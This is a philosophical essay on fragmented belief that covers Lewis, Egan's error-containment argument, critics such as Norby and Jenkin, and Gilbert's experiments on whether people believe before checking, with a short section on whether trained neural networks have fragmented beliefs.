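# Fragmented belief as a useful design for limited believers, and what it predicts about trained networks

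## What it means for a mind's beliefs to be divided

Mental fragmentation is the thesis that a mind's beliefs do not form a single body. Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri, in *The fragmented mind* (2021), describe an agent whose overall belief state divides into several smaller ones, called fragments, which need not be consistent with one another. The best-known example comes from David Lewis, who reported in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he had once believed three things about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway diverge by at least 50 degrees, which contradicts the third.

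Lewis did not notice the inconsistency because he never used all three beliefs at once. His belief about the street's direction belonged to one fragment and his belief about the railway's direction to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. He used different fragments in different situations. When he finally considered the beliefs together, he immediately changed his mind and concluded that both run roughly northeast–southwest.

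Lewis said little about how he behaved in the meantime, but Andy Egan imagines it in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021). When asked which way is north, this Lewis points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. To get from the street to the railway or back, he sets off at right angles, as if he thought they were parallel. Each of these habits fits a consistent mental map of Princeton, but it takes two maps to account for them all.

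### One map for everything

Many standard models of belief in philosophy represent everything a person believes at a given moment with a single object, and use that object to explain everything the person deliberately does. The object may be a set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that the person has not ruled out, a credence function that gives each claim a probability, or a consistent list of claims that includes whatever follows from them. In all these models the person is a unified believer, whose every belief is available to guide every action. Egan calls such beliefs "always on".

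Neither the possible-worlds version of the model nor the probabilistic one describes Lewis well. In the possible-worlds version, a person believes a claim if it holds in every world in the set. No world makes all three of Lewis's beliefs true, so his set is empty. Every claim holds trivially throughout an empty set, so he counts as believing everything, including obvious falsehoods. In the probabilistic version, if three claims cannot all be true, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is at most two thirds likely to be true. But nothing in how Lewis points and walks suggests that he is only moderately confident in any of the three.

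Egan objects that letting the single set of beliefs contain contradictions would still describe the wrong behaviour. Logicians have built systems in which a contradiction does not imply everything, and Lewis was writing about one family of them. But it is hard to say what a person would do if he always acted on the belief that a street both does and does not run east–west. Perhaps he would pick directions at random or give up. Lewis instead acts confidently on one consistent picture in one place and on a different consistent picture in another, which a single inconsistent set that is always active does not capture.

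A defender of the unified model could still say that only some of Lewis's pointing and walking expresses belief and that the rest is habit. This is coherent, but it rules out explaining by belief a good deal of conduct that looks as purposeful as any other, and the only reason for ruling it out is that the model can't otherwise account for that conduct.

### Pairs of information and circumstance

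The fragmented model keeps the old kind of object and uses more than one of them. In its simplest form it represents a believer by a set of pairs,

{(F₁, C₁), (F₂, C₂), …},

where each F is a body of information, consistent in itself, and each C is the range of circumstances in which F guides behaviour. For Lewis there are two pairs.

| Information (F) | Circumstances (C) |
|---|---|
| Nassau Street runs east–west, and the railway is parallel to it | On Nassau Street |
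| The railway runs north–south, and Nassau Street is parallel to it | On the train |

Without the right-hand column, the model would be the same for Lewis and for a counterpart who used the same two maps in the opposite places. A unified believer has only one pair, whose C covers everything.

Lewis proposed that a claim is true according to a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment of them. "The street runs east–west", "the railway runs north–south" and "the two are parallel" can then each be true according to his beliefs, but their conjunction is not, because no single fragment contains all three. Inferences from one premise remain safe, but inferences from two or more can fail when the premises come from different fragments. This keeps a fragmented believer from drawing absurd conclusions from his contradictions, but it can also make him miss sound conclusions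 that follow from his beliefs taken together.

Egan adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which Ron plays expert chess while sincerely giving terrible chess advice across a common room. We need one body of beliefs about strategy to explain his moves and another to explain his advice. Because he does both at once, he can't have changed his mind in between, so the case blocks the objection that Lewis merely changed his mind each time he boarded the train. It also shows that C has to specify kinds of behaviour as well as times and places.

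### Recall, recognition and the risk of triviality

Fragments can differ without contradicting each other. Egan imagines Lucille, who has seen *The Sound of Music*. When asked to name the youngest von Trapp child, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When asked whether the name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both questions call for the same information, so a unified model has trouble explaining both answers. Her hesitation is puzzling if she has the information, and her confidence is puzzling if she lacks it. In the fragmented model, the information that guides her answer to the yes-or-no question includes the name, but the information that guides her answer to the open question does not.

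The same thing happens with actions. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house, and went upstairs to check email on a desktop computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but that knowledge played no part in the decision to go upstairs.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, compare such cases to a telephone directory. A directory sorted by name and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the one sorted by number lets you quickly find out who has a given number. Elga and Rayo represent a person by an "access table", which lists the set of pairs above as rows, each giving a choice the person might face and the information available for it. The table doesn't describe the mechanism that produces the pattern. They count this as an advantage, because it lets a theorist ascribe the same information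 to creatures built in completely different ways.

Aaron Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* (2014) that talk of fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. Suppose a person acts on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" only means "guiding behaviour", this amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it. Norby does not think psychology will supply a better meaning either. Someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it when shown the letters "Sal", so fragments defined by such cues would divide memories that belong to the same memory system. The boundaries between fragments would then not match the boundaries that psychologists have found.

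The objection succeeds against a careless version of the model. Egan concedes that a theorist who may assign a new fragment to every action can fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo answer that the circumstances must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of what the person does. This requirement is a little vague, but it points to a usable test, which is to fix the circumstances first and then check whether the available information varies with them.

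Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief* (2021), go further and claim that human memory consists of separately accessible stores. Part of their evidence is an experiment that Johnson and Seifert published in 1994. Participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire began, and in one version the sixth message corrected this. Ten minutes later, over 90 per cent of the people in that version could recall the correction, yet 90 per cent of those who had seen a correction still referred to the paint or gas in their answers. One participant, asked why the fire had spread so quickly, replied that oil fires are hard to put out. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that people stored the false report and its correction in different fragments, and that questions about causes led them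 to access only the fragment containing the report.

That may be too strong. The correction offered no other cause for the fire, and some people may have mentioned the paint because they had nothing else to say. The experiment does show that a person can remember a correction and fail to use it when it is relevant, which is enough for fragmentation in the sense of the access table. It is harder to settle whether there are two stores or one store that people search badly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between the two, and admit they have no idea how to tell them apart.

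### Being divided, gaining from it, and being divided for that reason

Evidence of this kind bears on whether minds are fragmented. Whether fragmentation benefits them, and whether that benefit explains why they are fragmented, are separate questions. Suppose Lewis learned the direction of the street on foot and the direction of the railway from a train window. He would then have two maps because he had two separate sets of experiences. Even if keeping the maps apart saved him some effort, that saving would not explain why he had two.

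There are two arguments that division can be useful. Egan first made the argument from error containment in 2008. On this argument, a mind that cannot avoid forming some beliefs unreliably does better to confine those beliefs to a fragment, where they cause fewer further errors and misdirect less behaviour. More memory or faster processing would not remove this reason for division, because the problem is how the mind forms those beliefs.

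*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak 1983) argues that a mind with a large memory cannot search or check all of it every time it has to act or learns something new, so it must sort its beliefs by subject and look through only some of them. A mind fast enough to search everything in time would not have this reason to divide its beliefs.

Either argument could be sound even if the other failed, and they have different implications for what should happen as a mind's resources grow.

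Neither one establishes where the division came from. Cherniak claims that some division is necessary for a mind like ours, but he expressly does not claim that the division people actually have is the best one. He expects natural selection produced some of its basic features, and attributes the rest to culture and each person's habits.

### What a trained network stores

Any system that uses information to produce behaviour can have an access table, so we can ask whether artificial neural networks are fragmented without first deciding whether they have beliefs in the full sense. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products,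 and passes on a result.

A network's weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this with further examples, typically many millions. A language model is a network trained this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand documents on one subject. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the prompt, the text a user supplies, changes.

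A language model contains no sentence stating that Paris is the capital of France. Many weights help the model complete that sentence, and the same weights contribute to many other answers. A network with only one set of weights can still have fragmented beliefs, because a fragment is defined by which information guides which behaviour, and the same weights can produce one answer to a prompt and a conflicting answer to a rewording of it. Some networks are modular, meaning that their units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. Modularity is separate from fragmentation, since a modular network might give consistent answers everywhere and a network with no visible groups might contradict itself from one prompt to the next.

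Training does not guarantee agreement between fragments either. Egan points out that if every fragment took in every new piece of evidence, the fragments would grow more and more alike, so a mind that stays fragmented must be updating selectively. Training may be selective in this sense even though a single step can alter every weight in a network. The program calculates the changes from the error on the current examples, and it ordinarily does not check how the network would now answer a related question worded differently, so the new information may or may not carry over to that question.

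In trained networks too, a division can be useful without existing because it is useful. If keeping some information apart reduced a network's errors on its training examples, training could produce the division for that reason. But a network might also become divided just because its training texts presented the same fact in two settings with little shared wording, and this division might not make the network any more accurate.

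## Egan's case: a mind that cannot help believing what it perceives

In *Seeing and Believing* (2008), Egan first argued that fragmentation is useful because it keeps errors from spreading. He rejected the view that fragmentation is a defect, excusable only because nobody can hold everything they know in mind at once.

Egan has in mind unreliable mechanisms that form beliefs immediately, before the person can consider whether those beliefs are true. He argues that some human mechanisms probably work like this, and his main example is perception. A pencil standing in a glass of water looks bent. According to Jenkin's *Encapsulated Failures*, someone who understands refraction still forms a fleeting belief, at every glance, that the pencil is bent, and finds it hard not to grab at the place where a bent pencil would be. Psychologists disagree about how much human belief forms automatically,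 but Egan's argument applies to any mind in which some of it does.

### The steps of the argument

1. Some of a mind's ways of forming beliefs are unreliable and automatic, and the mind cannot switch them off.
2. In a unified mind, every belief is available for every inference and every action. A false belief that forms automatically can therefore lead to further false beliefs, and can misdirect any behaviour to which it is relevant.
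3. So if this mind were unified, some of the beliefs guiding all its behaviour would be ones that its evidence supports badly.
4. If it were fragmented, it could keep those beliefs in one fragment and have another fragment whose beliefs its evidence supports well.
5. Of these two states, the fragmented one is better. The false beliefs do less damage, and at least part of the mind follows the evidence.
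6. None of this depends on how much information the mind can process at once, so extra processing power would not remove the reason for being fragmented.
7. Some human ways of forming beliefs are unreliable and automatic, so people have this reason too.

Someone could accept all of this about possible minds and still deny the last step, which is a claim about human psychology.

Egan supports the comparison with a simple case in which a person has strong evidence for some claim. The person could be unified and believe the claim is false, or could have one fragment that includes the claim and another that includes neither the claim nor its negation. The fragmented state is better because one of its fragments responds to the evidence, while the unified state does not.

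It would be better still to be unified and believe the claim, but a mind with a faulty mechanism may not have that option, and Egan compares only the states open to it. He therefore concludes only that unity isn't always better, even for a mind with plenty of processing power, and his argument doesn't show that fragmentation is generally better.

Egan calls the benefit a quarantine. Suppose a woman sees a coiled rope at dusk and immediately believes it is a snake. If she is a unified believer, she may conclude that snakes live in the garden, that the children should stay indoors, and that the neighbour who told her there were no snakes is unreliable. If the belief stays in a fragment that plays no part in her general reasoning, she draws none of these conclusions.

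The quarantined belief also guides less of what she does. It may make her jump back, which does little harm if the snake is really a rope, but it does not make her cancel a garden party, because a different fragment guides decisions of that kind.

The quarantine keeps the false belief out of her reasoning from the start, which matters because later corrections are often incomplete. Egan points out that people who drop a belief after learning that its evidence was bad sometimes keep the conclusions they drew from it. A mind could also deal with this problem by recording its reasons for each belief, so that it could find and withdraw whatever depended on a mistake.

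### An invented example

The size of the benefit depends on how often the mechanism goes wrong and how well the mind can detect its errors. In an example with invented numbers, a mind receives 100 perceptual reports, 5 of them false, and automatically believes them all. It can draw three conclusions from each belief, all true if the report is true and all false if it is false.

If the mind is unified, it draws 15 false conclusions from the 5 false reports, so it has 20 false beliefs in total. It also draws 285 true conclusions from the 95 true reports, so it has 380 true beliefs.

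Now suppose that the mind has two fragments. The perceptual fragment takes in every report but draws no conclusions. The checked fragment does the mind's general reasoning, and takes in only the reports that pass a check. The check stops 4 of the 5 false reports and 2 of the 95 true ones. The one false report that gets through leads to 3 false conclusions, so the checked fragment contains 4 false beliefs. It also lacks 8 true beliefs, which are the 2 true reports that the check stopped and the 6 conclusions that would have followed from them.

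The check has therefore kept out 16 false beliefs, but also 8 true ones. The mind still has 4 further false beliefs in its perceptual fragment because it could not help forming them. Across both fragments, it has 8 false beliefs, compared with 20 in the unified mind.

The result is very different if perception is more reliable. Suppose only 1 report in 1,000 is false, and the check still stops four fifths of false reports and 2 in every 95 true ones. Per 1,000 reports, it now stops about 21 true ones, so the checked fragment misses about 84 true beliefs while avoiding 3.2 false ones on average.

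| | Unified mind | Checked fragment |
|---|---|---|
| **5 in 100 reports false** | | |
| False beliefs | 20 | 4 |
| True beliefs | 380 | 372 |
| **1 in 1,000 reports false** | | |
| False beliefs | 4 | 0.8 |
| True beliefs | 3,996 | about 3,912 |

We can work out where the balance tips. Let *p* be the share of reports that are false, *d* the share of false reports that the check stops, and *r* the share of true reports that it stops. Let *w* be the harm of having one false belief divided by the harm of missing one true belief. The check does more good than harm when

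*w* × *p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *r*.

At the rates above, if a false belief is as bad as a missing true one, the check is worth having only if more than 1 report in 39 is false. If only 1 in 1,000 is false, the check is worth having only if a false belief does at least 26 times as much harm as a missing true one. That might be the case for a belief about which mushrooms are safe to eat, but it is unlikely for most of what a person sees in a day.

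The number of conclusions per belief does not appear in the formula, because it multiplies the gains and the losses equally. False beliefs lead to more false beliefs, but this alone does not justify a quarantine, since true beliefs lead to more true beliefs in the same way. The balance changes somewhat when a conclusion needs several premises, because a single false premise can undermine it. Suppose that in the first version of the example each conclusion rests on ten reports. Out of every 100 such conclusions, the unified mind would draw about 40 that rest on at least one false report. The checked fragment would draw only about 5 of these, but would also miss about 11 conclusions that rest entirely on true reports. It avoids roughly three bad conclusions for each good one it loses, compared with two when each conclusion needs a single report.

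The check also has to tell true reports from false ones reasonably well. If it stopped a fifth of all reports, true and false alike, in the first version it would keep out 4 false beliefs but also 76 true ones. The checked fragment also has to be the one that guides important decisions. A person who has worked out that the rope is a rope gains nothing if she plans the rest of her week using the fragment in which she believes it is a snake.

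The most important condition is that the mind can't apply the check to all of its beliefs. If it could check each report before believing it, or reliably delete a false belief soon afterwards, a unified mind with the same check would end up with 372 true beliefs and only 4 false ones. The fragmented mind has those same beliefs in its checked fragment and another 4 false ones in its perceptual fragment, so fragmentation is only the second-best solution.

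The example also shows why more processing power need not remove the advantage of being divided. Suppose the extra power were used for a perfect check that stopped all 5 false reports and no true ones. The checked fragment would contain no false beliefs, while a unified mind that still believed every report would have 20. The advantage of being divided would grow with the better check, though it would shrink if perception made fewer mistakes. Egan's argument differs most from Cherniak's in how it treats processing power, since Cherniak's would not apply to a fast enough mind.

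### Beliefs that nobody can live by

Egan's second kind of case involves argument instead of perception. Someone takes a philosophy class and becomes convinced that there is no free will, that nothing causes anything, that nobody ever has a reason to do anything, or that we should not infer the future from the past. It is hard to keep any of these beliefs in mind while deciding what to do. Egan suggests that fragmentation might be a rational response, with the philosophical belief guiding what the person says in the seminar and ordinary beliefs about causes and choices guiding how they play billiards afterwards.

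These cases do not fit the error-containment argument very well. The belief about the snake is quarantined because it is likely to be false, but the belief that there is no free will may be true, and the person may have excellent arguments for it. Confining that belief to the seminar room protects her from the consequences of acting on it, whether or not it is true.

Egan suggested that if a person's evidence supports a claim, it is better for that claim to be available for more purposes. In conversation with him, the philosopher Carolina Flores pointed out that sceptical philosophical beliefs may be an exception. The evidence may support them strongly, yet it may be better, at least practically, for them to guide very little.

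Egan accepts that this complicates things, and adds two similar cases. An animal may do better to act as if a predator is nearby even when the evidence suggests otherwise, because running from nothing is much less harmful than staying put when there is a predator. A person may also do better with a somewhat inflated view of her own abilities. In each case the most useful belief differs from the one the evidence best supports.

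It is unclear whether error containment can explain the free will case. A cautious thinker might quarantine the conclusion of a clever argument for an impossible way of living, because such an argument may be more likely to contain a hidden mistake than our ordinary beliefs are. But then it is unclear why she should fully believe the conclusion even in the seminar. She could treat it as an interesting possibility without any part of her mind being certain of it. Nothing forces her to believe it in the way that an illusion forces a belief on someone looking at a pencil.

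If the free will case does support fragmentation, it resembles the case of perception in that thinking faster would not solve the problem. Believing that there is no free will would still undermine deliberation.

### How far an update should spread

A quarantine works only if it keeps some information from spreading. This conflicts with the idea that a rational person should make whatever she learns available to her whole mind.

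*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops a theory of rational choice for fragmented believers, using access tables whose rows contain probabilities. In its model of logical thought, a person who works out that one claim follows from another first adds this to the fragment she is using, then updates all her other fragments with it.

Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, objects that requiring a person to update every fragment is far too demanding. Updating the active fragment should be enough to count as reasoning well. We could separately assess how far the new information has spread, and do so by degree, so that a person does better the more widely it spreads and does not fail just because it missed one remote fragment.

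The idea that a mind does better the more widely it can use a piece of information is easiest to accept for logic. If one claim really does follow from another, knowing this cannot mislead anyone, so the only drawback of using it more widely is the effort. But a perceptual report may well be false, and then its harm also grows as it spreads. An assessment by degree therefore has to credit a mind both for spreading good information and for confining bad information. Egan's account of how to compare fragmented states allows for this by considering both how widely a person can use what is true and how much of her behaviour a falsehood guides.

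He does not offer a way to measure either. Counting fragments would not work, because one fragment might guide everything a person does at work while another guides only her crosswords. It also matters which information is available in which situation. Someone driving in Baltimore needs her beliefs about Baltimore, but not those about New Brunswick. If only her beliefs about New Brunswick were available, she would be lost, even with the same amount of information.

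A person can also act sensibly on the active fragment and still go wrong. Egan imagines working on his comments at a time when he has promised to collect his children from school. Given only the information he is using, staying at his desk is the best choice, but that information should have included the promise. Every quarantine carries this risk, because a belief it keeps out of a decision may be true and relevant.

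### Why not just be less confident?

A mind that can check its perceptual reports seems to have a simpler option. It can stay unified and give less credence to the doubtful reports. Egan and Elga (2005) defend a policy of this kind in *I can't believe I'm stupid*. They argue that people who learn that one of their faculties is unreliable should hold the beliefs it produces less strongly and give them up more readily. How much less strongly depends on how unreliable the faculty is and how good their other sources are. If the faculty tends to get things wrong, they should suspend judgement.

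In the invented example, this policy would work better than fragmentation. Of the 94 reports that pass the check, 93 are true, so the mind could be about 99 per cent confident in each. Of the 6 that fail, 2 are true, so it could be about 33 per cent confident in each. It would not be certain of any falsehood or have to discard the 2 true reports that failed.

The objection is right about any mind that can lower its confidence in beliefs from an unreliable faculty. Egan's argument concerns minds that cannot, and a mind may be able to check a belief without being able to act on the result. Someone who knows about refraction has already checked the belief that the pencil is bent and found it false. She would reduce her confidence in it to almost nothing if she could, but on Jenkin's account she goes on forming the belief every time she looks. The two papers are therefore compatible, because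 a person should lower her confidence in an unreliable faculty if she can, and fragmentation limits the damage if she can't.

This reply depends on why she can't. Perhaps nothing she knows can affect the mechanism that produces the belief, as with the pencil. Or perhaps she could correct the belief but is too busy. Bendaña and Mandelbaum favour a theory on which people at first believe every statement they understand, and can then reject it if they have the time, attention and inclination. If a lack of time or attention is the only problem, more processing power would help, because a mind with attention to spare could reject each falsehood soon after believing it and would have much less need for a quarantine. So Egan's claim that more power would not help is more convincing for illusions that persist despite knowledge than for false statements that people are too distracted to reject.

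Even perception can change over longer periods. Jenkin discusses chess masters who, after years of practice, can see at a glance that a move such as castling is available. Their knowledge of the rules has changed how the board looks. When this kind of learning succeeds, the mechanism becomes more reliable, and there is less reason to confine the beliefs it produces.

### Useful or rational?

A state of mind can be useful without being rational. Jenkin gives the example of in-group bias, the tendency to favour people of one's own race, party or country. It may have given our ancestors an evolutionary advantage, but it is still irrational. A critic could likewise say that fragmentation may spare us some trouble, but that a person with contradictory beliefs is still irrational.

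Jenkin's own theory is about how severely to judge beliefs like these. It starts from the requirement that a belief should respond to all the relevant reasons its owner has. But some parts of the mind cannot use information stored in other parts, which Jenkin calls informational encapsulation. Encapsulation comes in degrees, and Jenkin treats the separation between fragments of belief as one form of it.

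Jenkin uses the name Lenience for the view that the requirement does not apply to a belief when encapsulation keeps the relevant reasons from influencing it. Jenkin thinks this view excuses too much. Lewis had everything he needed to work out which way Nassau Street ran, and his contradictory beliefs about Princeton were plainly irrational. The opposite view, Austerity, is that the requirement applies in full however the mind is built. Jenkin thinks this is too harsh on someone who cannot help seeing a pencil as bent.

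Jenkin instead proposes Architectural Sensitivity, which holds that the requirement always applies, but that a belief that fails to respond to reasons because of encapsulation is less irrational the more encapsulated the system that produced it. On this view, Lewis's beliefs were highly irrational, because he could bring them together as soon as he thought about them, while the belief that the pencil is bent is only very weakly irrational.

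Jenkin also compares two employees who have both had good reviews, raises and praise. One believes she is doing well but feels anxious and inadequate. The other feels confident but keeps believing she is about to be fired. The second seems more irrational, which Jenkin explains by arguing that emotions are more encapsulated than ordinary beliefs.

This theory fits our reactions to these examples, and Jenkin claims no other support for it. It gives only a rough ordering, because encapsulation depends on how often, how quickly and in what range of situations one part of the mind can use information from another, and there is no agreed way to combine these.

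Architectural Sensitivity and Egan's argument can both be correct, because they are about different things. Jenkin asks whether a particular belief is irrational, while Egan compares whole possible states of mind. The belief that the pencil is bent could be slightly irrational even if a mind that limits its influence is better than one that lets it guide everything.

The critic is also too quick to treat the benefit as merely practical. In the perceptual case, the fragmented mind has fewer false beliefs than the unified one, and part of it follows the evidence where the unified one does not. We normally count these as advantages when we assess beliefs. The critic's objection is stronger in the free will case, where the benefit is that the person can go on living her life. Egan says it is unclear whether the assessment of fragmented states is practical or epistemic (concerned with truth and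 evidence), and leaves the question open. Elga and Rayo take his 2008 paper to suggest that fragmentation might be "practically indispensable" for creatures whose perception resembles ours. That would make fragmentation a useful design, whether or not it is also rational.

### Whether there is anything to build

Egan also faces Norby's objection that talk of fragments merely redescribes behaviour. If Norby is right, the quarantine cannot explain why a person makes fewer mistakes, and there is nothing in the mind that evolution could have favoured for keeping errors from spreading.

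Norby also argues that a theory of fragments gives us no way to distinguish belief from acceptance, which means going along with something for a particular purpose. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know that his tooth isn't gold, but I talk as if it were, because correcting you would be a distraction. According to Norby, a theory of fragments can support only one general claim about belief, that a person who believes something will act on it in some circumstances. That is also true of a person who only accepts it, as I do here.

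This is particularly awkward for Egan because a quarantine reduces the range of behaviour that a belief guides, so the better it works, the less the contained state resembles a belief. Someone might look at the pencil, think for an instant that it is bent, and then reason and act as if it were straight. Many philosophers would prefer to describe this person as a unified believer to whom the pencil looks bent. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, notes that most philosophers have abandoned the theory that perceptual experience includes belief, and that known illusions seem to count against it.

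The two states still differ. I can stop pretending that the tooth is gold whenever I like, and I will as soon as money depends on it. On Jenkin's account, the person looking at the pencil cannot stop forming the thought that it is bent, and the thought affects where she reaches before she can prevent it. Norby anticipates that someone might distinguish belief from acceptance by their causes, and replies that this leaves out the difference in what the two states do. Here, however, the difference in causes leads to a difference in behaviour.

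Egan's argument may work even if the contained state is not a belief. Any state that can supply premises for inference and guide action will do damage when it is false, and less damage if the mind keeps it away from most inferences and actions. If we decide that these states are only appearances, the argument still shows that a mind should be built to keep appearances from passing straight into its general reasoning, but it no longer shows that the mind's beliefs should be fragmented.

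Norby also objects that fragments may not correspond to anything in the mind. One possible reply for a defender of Egan is to follow Elga and Rayo and leave the mechanism open. An engineer can specify that a bridge must carry ten tonnes without specifying how to build it, and a defender of Egan could similarly specify only that a mind must keep its errors from spreading. But this would predict only how a mind behaves, not how its memory is organised.

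The bolder answer is that fragments are real stores, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose rules for how the mind creates and uses them. The mind creates a new store when a person enters a new environment, and what the person learns there goes into it. Returning to the environment, or hearing about it, reopens the store. These rules have testable consequences, so they do more than redescribe behaviour.

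They cite an experiment that Hupbach and colleagues published in 2008. Participants memorised a list of twenty everyday objects, which the experimenters placed in a blue basket. Later they learned a second list, laid out on a table. Some first returned to the original room, where the experimenters asked what they remembered of the first task. The others learned the second list in a different room with a different experimenter. When the participants later tried to recall the first list, those who had received the reminder wrongly included many objects from the second, but they did not make the opposite mistake. The others made fewer mistakes, equally in both directions.

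Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the store containing the first list, so the new objects went into it. This accounts for the one-sided pattern of mistakes, which Norby's trivial version of the theory could not have predicted. But a single memory that labels each item with where the person learned it might produce a similar result, so the experiment does not establish that the stores are separate.

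A more specific theory is also easier to refute. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, a chapter in the same volume as Egan's, describes a dilemma where fragments are either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted".

Even if Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right about the stores, their rules sort information mainly by where a person acquired it, whereas Egan's quarantine would have to sort it by how likely it is to be false. The closest they come is suggesting that when two beliefs in the same store contradict each other, the mind may move one to another store, which cuts its connections to other beliefs and makes it less likely to become active again. This would isolate an error if the mind moved the false belief, but they present it as a hypothesis. An unreliable belief that contradicted nothing else in its store would stay where it was.

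## Gilbert's experiments: do people believe before they check?

Egan's argument applies to real people only if they form some beliefs before they can check them. The best-known evidence that they do comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who tested two old accounts of what happens when someone understands a statement. René Descartes thought that we first understand an idea and only then decide whether to accept or reject it. Baruch Spinoza thought that we automatically accept an idea as part of understanding it, before any check, and that rejecting it takes further effort.

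In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare the mind to a library that has to distinguish fiction from nonfiction. In Descartes's library, the librarian puts a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so a book without a tag clearly has not been assessed. In Spinoza's library, only fiction gets a tag. This saves work, but a newly arrived novel looks like nonfiction until the librarian has read it.

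If both librarians finish their work, nobody can tell the two systems apart by asking about a book. The difference appears only if something interrupts a librarian before they tag the book.

### Interrupting the check

In the first experiment of the 1990 paper, 35 students tried to learn what they thought were Hopi words. Each sentence, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", appeared for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

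If Descartes was right, accepting and rejecting are two possible results of the same assessment, so an interruption should disrupt both about equally. If Spinoza was right, the students had already accepted each sentence when the label appeared. Only the label "false" then required them to change their minds, and the tone could prevent that. Interruption should therefore make people remember more false statements as true, but not more true statements as false.

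| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements remembered as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements remembered as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements remembered as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements remembered as true | 21% | 33% |

These results fit Spinoza's model, but the evidence is weak. The rise from 21 to 33 per cent narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the rise amounts to about 8 answers out of 70. Correct answers about false statements also fell by 20 percentage points, and only 12 of those points went to "true". The rest presumably went to "no information" or "never seen", the answers we would expect from someone who had not taken a view.

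The second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Twenty women watched videos of smiling men, and learned either just before or just after each face whether the man's happiness was real. On some trials they also had to judge the pitch of a tone. This interruption reduced correct answers about the insincere faces from 65 to 35 per cent, while correct answers about the sincere ones went from 60 to 65 per cent. Learning beforehand that a face was insincere made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this to suggest that people cannot choose to start from disbelief, but they had usable results from only 18 women, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

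The third experiment involved no interruption. Students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark and then judged whether further sentences about it were true. They correctly rejected 83.1 per cent of the false sentences they were seeing for the first time, but only 75.5 per cent of those they had read quickly, without judging them, about ten seconds earlier.

Familiarity might explain this even if people don't automatically accept what they read. People typically judge a statement more likely to be true if they have encountered it before (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025, *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments*). Gilbert and colleagues reply that students who had already judged a sentence did better the second time, so repetition alone cannot explain the result. But those students could remember their earlier answer, which may have outweighed any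 effect of familiarity.

In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone came closer to what matters for Egan, because they measured what people did with false information. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum describes one of their experiments in *Thinking is Believing* (2014), his defence of Spinoza's model. People read reports of two crimes as the text moved across a screen, with true details in black and false ones in red. Half of them also had to watch a row of digits and press a button whenever a 5 appeared. Everyone then recommended a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

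| | False details made the crime seem milder | False details made the crime seem worse |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 6 years | 7 years |
| Watching for digits | 5 years | 11 years |

False details that people could have recognised as false therefore influenced an important decision, at least when people were busy. It is less clear that they believed those details before checking them. Busy readers may have lost track of which details were in red. Someone who can't remember whether a detail was false may well use it, because people generally expect crime reports to be accurate.

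### Guessing "true"

The memory experiments face the same problem, since a person who has forgotten a label may guess that it was "true". Gilbert and colleagues considered this and pointed out that when students in the Hopi experiment claimed to recognise a sentence they had never seen, they called it false more often than true. But people might guess differently when they remember a sentence and have forgotten only its label.

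Guessing could explain the results of the experiment with faces, because "true" and "false" were the only answers allowed. After an interruption, the women correctly identified 65 per cent of the sincere faces and 35 per cent of the insincere ones, which means they answered "true" for 65 per cent of each kind. They would have produced the same figures if the interruption had made them forget both labels and they had guessed "true" about two times in three, which is a natural guess about a smiling man. Spinoza's model can also fit these figures, but its defenders must explain why the women answered "false" so often if they had accepted every smile and the tone had stopped them rejecting any.

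Later researchers tried to separate memory from guessing. In 2016 Street and Kingstone reported that distraction led to more "true" answers when people had to choose between "true" and "false", but not when they could also answer "unsure". In 2019 Nadarevic and Erdfelder repeated the Hopi experiment with a statistical model that estimates guessing separately. With general-knowledge claims, distraction impaired memory for both the "true" and "false" labels. With invented translations like Gilbert's, it impaired memory only for "true", the opposite of what Spinoza's model predicts. In *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, which explores the consequences of that model, Bongiorno (2021) acknowledges that these results were very different from Gilbert's.

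Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, tested the tagging system. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented products, most with a badge marking the claim as true or false and the rest with no badge. In Spinoza's library, where only false claims need a tag, a "true" badge adds nothing, so people should confuse claims marked true with unchecked ones and remember "false" badges better. They found no significant difference in memory for the two badges, whether most of the claims were true or most were false. The study was large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points.

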